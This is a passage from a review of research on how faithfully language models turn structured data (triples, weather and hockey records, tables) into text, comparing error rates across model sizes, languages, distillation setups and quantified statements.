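| Medium (4) | 4.94 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.29 |
| Small (3) | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 1.43 |

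Any flaw lowers a text's score by at least one point, so an average of 4.97 means Kimi K3 found flaws in at most about three texts in a hundred. The real share of flawed texts is probably higher, because Kimi K3 gave higher scores than the human annotators.

Size mattered most among the smaller models. Across all languages, scores rose from 3.49 for Qwen3 1.7B to 4.84 for Qwen3.5 9B, but above that size they did not rise steadily. Gemma 4 31B scored 4.94, slightly more than the much larger Qwen3.5 122B (4.90), and gpt-oss-120b came first with 4.96. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which Kochelka and colleagues added as a reference point, scored 4.92. *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (2025) makes the opposite claim, but in all three 2026 studies, larger models usually made fewer errors.

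Most models did worse on longer inputs. The average score fell from 4.53 for a single triple to 4.36 for sets of four to nine, and Qwen3 1.7B's score fell from 3.69 to 3.25. The best of the nine models, gpt-oss-120b, scored equally well at every length when Kimi K3 was the judge. When DeepSeek was the judge, its score fell from 4.95 to 4.66, so it is unclear whether length affects it.

Kochelka and colleagues also classified the errors that Kimi K3 flagged. The table gives the percentage of texts with each kind of error across all four languages. Each range covers three groups of inputs, which the model that wrote the texts had labelled factual, fictional or counterfactual.

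| Error | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language, or triples copied unchanged | 0.6–0.8 | 20.6–34.6 |
| Unsupported information | 0.6–0.7 | 3.6–12.8 |
| Missing fact | 0.3–0.5 | 7.1–9.7 |
| Wrong relation between the right entities | 0.7–1.3 | 4.1–6.1 |
| Reversed relation | 0.4–0.8 | 2.6–2.9 |
| Wrong entity or value | 0.6–0.7 | 2.1–4.7 |

A reversed relation swaps the roles of two entities. One triple stated that Ferdinand d'Este was the voice of Rákosníček, a cartoon character, and Gemma 4 E2B wrote "Ferdinand d'Este voiced by Rákosníček." Qwen3.5 122B, one of the large models, left out a fact. Given the date when builders laid the foundation stone of the National Theatre in Prague, it wrote a Czech sentence that mentioned the date and the stone but not the theatre.

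The judge probably classed any incorrect merges it noticed as wrong relations. For the large models, wrong relations were at least as common as any other error, at around one text in a hundred. Incorrect merges have probably become much rarer since Kasner and Dušek's 2022 experiments, but the figures are not directly comparable, because Kasner and Dušek read the texts themselves and an LLM judge may accept a merge that sounds plausible.

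### Languages with little training text

Upper Sorbian has about 25,000 speakers, and the small models' score of 1.43 mostly reflects their failure to write the language at all. Kimi K3 classified 36% of the texts meant to be in Upper Sorbian as being in another language, copying the triples or degenerating into repetition, compared with 0.1% of the English ones. The judge was instructed to give the lowest score to any text in the wrong language and to list only one error for it. This probably explains why Kimi K3 reported unsupported information in only 1.5% of the Upper Sorbian texts, half the rate for English. The lower rate does not mean that the models were more faithful in Upper Sorbian.

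The large models kept to the facts in Upper Sorbian but wrote the language badly. They scored 3.53 for fluency, which is 1.32 points below their faithfulness score. The gap in English was 0.54 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored 4.93 for faithfulness in Upper Sorbian and 4.98 in English.

A system can handle a second language by writing in English and then translating. The GEM contest allows a rough comparison for Spanish, which has far more training text than Upper Sorbian. OSU CompLing fine-tuned Llama 2 to write Spanish directly, whereas DCU-NLG-PBN fine-tuned Mistral to write English and then used machine translation. Sedoc and colleagues report that, on the WebNLG inputs, crowd workers rated the direct system significantly higher for including all the facts, at 6.09 out of 7 against 5.88. The two tied on avoiding additions. In English, where neither team translated, DCU-NLG-PBN scored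 well ahead on completeness, at 5.44 against 4.77. The translation step may therefore have lost some facts, though the teams' models also differed in other ways.

### Implausible facts

In Kimi K3's scores, the penalty for counterfactual data averaged 0.049 points across the nine models, with about 0.02 for the large models and 0.07 for the small ones. The average penalty for fictional data was 0.030. In a few texts, a model did override the data. Llama 4 Scout, which restored the true date of the Battle of White Mountain, also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born.

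The penalty may be small partly because the models often failed to recognise that the data was false. Kochelka and colleagues asked each model to class the inputs as factual, fictional or counterfactual. The best model was right 54% of the time, and the small models did little better than the one third expected from guessing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when the large models classed an input as counterfactual, their texts still averaged 4.92, compared with 4.94 for inputs they classed as factual.

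Kochelka and colleagues also told the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false. This worsened the average score by only 0.012 points.

The GEM contest found a larger effect with older models. The table gives crowd workers' ratings, from 1 to 7, for the absence of additions on the three versions of the data.

| Entry | Design | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
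| DipInfo-UniTo | Split, write with Mistral 7B, join | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B, one stage | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |

RDFpyrealb applies the same rules whether or not a name is real, so its ratings can show whether raters marked texts down for strange content. Its ratings fell by at most 0.08, which suggests that raters did so only slightly, if at all. The larger falls for the two neural systems therefore probably reflect errors in their texts.

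Working in stages did not clearly protect a model from this problem. DipInfo-UniTo's human ratings fell less than DCU-NLG-PBN's on counterfactual data (0.28 against 0.43) but more on fictional data (0.39 against 0.20). LLM judges in the same contest recorded smaller drops, such as 0.19 for DCU-NLG-PBN on counterfactual data, less than half the drop in human ratings.

Kochelka and colleagues did not test a staged system. For short triple sets, the best evidence on system design is still the earlier work by Osuji and colleagues, in which a single GPT-4.1 prompt did as well as a multi-agent system.

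### Long and varied records

Much real data is longer and messier than a few triples. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) introduces QUINTD, a tool that downloads fresh records from five public sources. Models use these records to write a five-day weather forecast, a summary of an ice hockey game, a description of a phone, a caption for a chart of health statistics, and a description of a Wikidata entity. The records come without reference texts, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

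Three open 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-3.5 each generated texts for 500 records, 100 from each of five sources. Crowd workers and GPT-4 separately marked the words that were wrong.

| Model | Texts with an error, crowd workers | Texts with an error, GPT-4 | Errors per text, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.6% | 94.0% | 3.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2% | 93.0% | 3.85 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75.6% | 89.4% | 2.58 |
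| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 75.8% | 1.39 |

The errors varied by task. Descriptions of Wikidata entities contained about one claim per text that the data could neither confirm nor refute, but only about one per ten texts that contradicted the data. The models seem to have added information when the input was short. Weather forecasts averaged more than eight errors each.

Models can make false statements from true values. In a forecast for the German town of Niemegk, GPT-3.5 wrote that temperatures on 4 January would range from 2.17°C to 9.55°C, and an annotator marked the higher figure as wrong. Llama 2 and Mistral gave 9.55°C as the temperature on 3 January, which the annotators accepted, so GPT-3.5 apparently assigned a real value to the wrong day. This is close to incorrect fact merging, since the number and the date both come from the data but don't belong together.

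In other texts, a model added a detail typical of the subject. Mistral listed NFC, a short-range wireless technology, among the features of a Gigabyte phone, and both the annotator and GPT-4 marked this as false.

Kasner and Dušek also describe how the input can cause errors. When a record gave a wind speed without a unit, the models tended to guess one, so the researchers added units to the data. Some inputs were longer than 10,000 tokens, which left no room for a worked example. When the researchers included only the example's text, without its data, the models copied names from it into their own texts.

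Kasner and Dušek did not compare one-stage generation with any other design, because most existing systems need reference texts for training and QUINTD has none.

### The same records with newer models

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) evaluates GPT-4.1 and several sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, on the same test records. The table gives the average number of errors per text, excluding omissions, as counted by GPT-5.1. The columns marked "WebNLG" show results for the models after fine-tuning on WebNLG's triples and texts.

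| Task | Input length (tokens) | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 32B, WebNLG | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B, WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata entities | 122 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Ice hockey | 335 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| Phones | 1,280 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 1.22 | 2.16 |
| Health charts | 3,742 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 2.11 | 2.61 |
| Weather | 3,294 | 0.76 | 2.53 | 1.86 | 6.10 | 16.66 |

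GPT-4.1 averaged 0.57 errors per text over the five tasks, whereas GPT-3.5 had averaged 2.42 by GPT-4's count and 1.39 by the crowd workers' count. The improvement is probably too large to be explained by the difference in judges. GPT-4.1's error rate is still much higher than on short triple sets, where it received nearly perfect ratings on WebNLG.

Input length explains only part of the variation between tasks. The health chart inputs are slightly longer than the weather forecast inputs, yet every model made fewer errors on the health charts. A health chart follows one quantity over time, while a weather forecast condenses many readings of temperature, wind and rain into a few sentences. GPT-4.1 did worst on the phone task, which has much shorter inputs than either.

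Fine-tuning on WebNLG helped the 32-billion-parameter model on four of the five tasks, but it raised the smallest model's errors in weather forecasts from 6.10 to 16.66 per text. Qwen3 8B also got worse on weather, from 3.37 to 5.21. Learning to describe short triple sets therefore does not prepare a small model for long records, and good results on WebNLG do not reliably predict how it will perform on them.

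### What distillation achieved

Song and colleagues then tried to make the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, more faithful through distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from texts written by a larger one (the teacher). In the most successful version, the teacher was the 32B model fine-tuned on WebNLG. It wrote texts for records from the five sources, and the student trained on these pairs of records and texts. This method needs no human-written texts for the new tasks.

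Each source had only 100 development records, so the researchers made more inputs by taking parts of each record. A hockey record has eight blocks of information, which can form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty subsets, so 100 records give 25,500 inputs. The researchers made further variants by swapping blocks between records or altering values. The table compares the student trained on this mixture with its teacher and with the untrained 1.7B model.

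| Task | Qwen3 1.7B, prompted | Student, 1.7B | Teacher, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata entities | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Ice hockey | 1.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Phones | 1.22 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Health charts | 2.11 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Weather | 6.10 | 4.47 | 1.86 |

On three of the tasks, a model about a nineteenth of the teacher's size made roughly as few errors. Weather remained difficult. A student trained only on partial records did better on weather, with 2.01 errors per text, but worse on the other four tasks. Song and colleagues also report that a distilled model beat both GPT-4.1 and the prompted Qwen3 32B on four tasks, but they used the test results to choose the best variant for each task, which makes the students look somewhat better than they would on new data.

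A model could make fewer errors simply by saying less, so two LLM judges rated how much of the data each text covered. The student models covered more than the other models of the same size and nearly as much as the best teacher.

Distillation was much better at removing uncheckable claims than incorrect ones. Averaged over the tasks, the best student made 0.05 uncheckable claims per text, against 0.53 for the prompted model of the same size. It still made 1.13 incorrect claims per text, while the large models made between 0.14 and 0.50. Many of its remaining errors were in weather forecasts.

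Training on a mixture of partial and altered versions of existing records reduced errors more than collecting more real data. With the same teacher, the student made 1.12 errors per chart caption when it trained on 500 complete records per source, compared with 0.36 when it trained on the mixture. Song and colleagues suggest that the teacher describes a partial record more accurately than a full one.

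If Song and colleagues are right, splitting a long record before writing might also reduce errors, which is why Oliverio and colleagues split up triple sets. Song and colleagues did not test this. They cite an earlier multi-stage method by Xiang and colleagues, but it relies on existing training texts, which these tasks lack.

### Statements that need a calculation

A text about a table often contains claims that appear in no single cell, such as "most patients are over 60." Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, tested statements with words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". Each of these words asserts a relation between two sets of rows. If R is the set of rows that the statement is about and S is the set with the property it mentions, "most" is true when

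|R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

One example table lists patients with their age, diagnosis and smoking status. In five of its rows, three patients are over 60, aged 62, 68 and 76, and only the 62-year-old smokes. "Most" means more than half, so "Most patients over 60 smoke" is false and "Most patients over 60 do not smoke" is true. Both sentences use the same column names and values, so a check that only looks for content absent from the table would accept both.

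GPT-5.5 generated 100 tables of 15 rows each. Four open-weight models then wrote 20 statements per table, and each wrote a Python program to test its own. The model received the column names but not the cell values while writing the program, so that it had to express the general rule. Running the program on the table gave a verdict for each statement. Human annotators checked the statements for 30 tables per model.

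| Model | True, program, all tables | True, program, 30 tables | True, annotators, same 30 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87.3% | 89.0% | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.8% | 94.3% | 96.5% |

Hardly any of the false statements came from outside information. Between 96% and 100% of each model's statements referred only to names and values in the table. For Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 100%, yet over 40% of its statements were false. Like incorrect fact merging, this error produces a false claim from correct data.

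The best of these models, GPT-OSS 120B, also had the highest faithfulness score in Kochelka and colleagues' experiment. Annotators judged 3.5% of its statements false. If the errors fell independently, a set of 20 statements would contain at least one false statement about half the time.

The programs disagreed with the annotators on 211 statements, and in 172 of those cases the program rejected a true statement. Some programs treated "most" as "all", and others rejected "X or Y" when only one of the two was true. The weakest model wrote both the least accurate statements and the least reliable programs, which agreed with the annotators 80% of the time, compared with 97.5% for GPT-OSS 120B.

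The comparison between models is also uneven because each model wrote its own mix of statements. GPT-OSS 20B wrote mainly statements about all the rows in a group and used only about three quarters of the five statement types on average, whereas Llama 3.1 70B used nearly all of them. GPT-OSS 20B's lead may come partly from this narrower range. Some models also failed to produce usable output for some tables, and GPT-OSS 20B completed only 78 of the 100.

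Eida and colleagues used the programs to measure accuracy and did not feed the verdicts back to the model for correction. They also did not test a system that calculates before it writes, or compare it with writing in a single step. They cite one such system, by Pérez and colleagues (2025), which queries a database in SQL and then puts the results into words.
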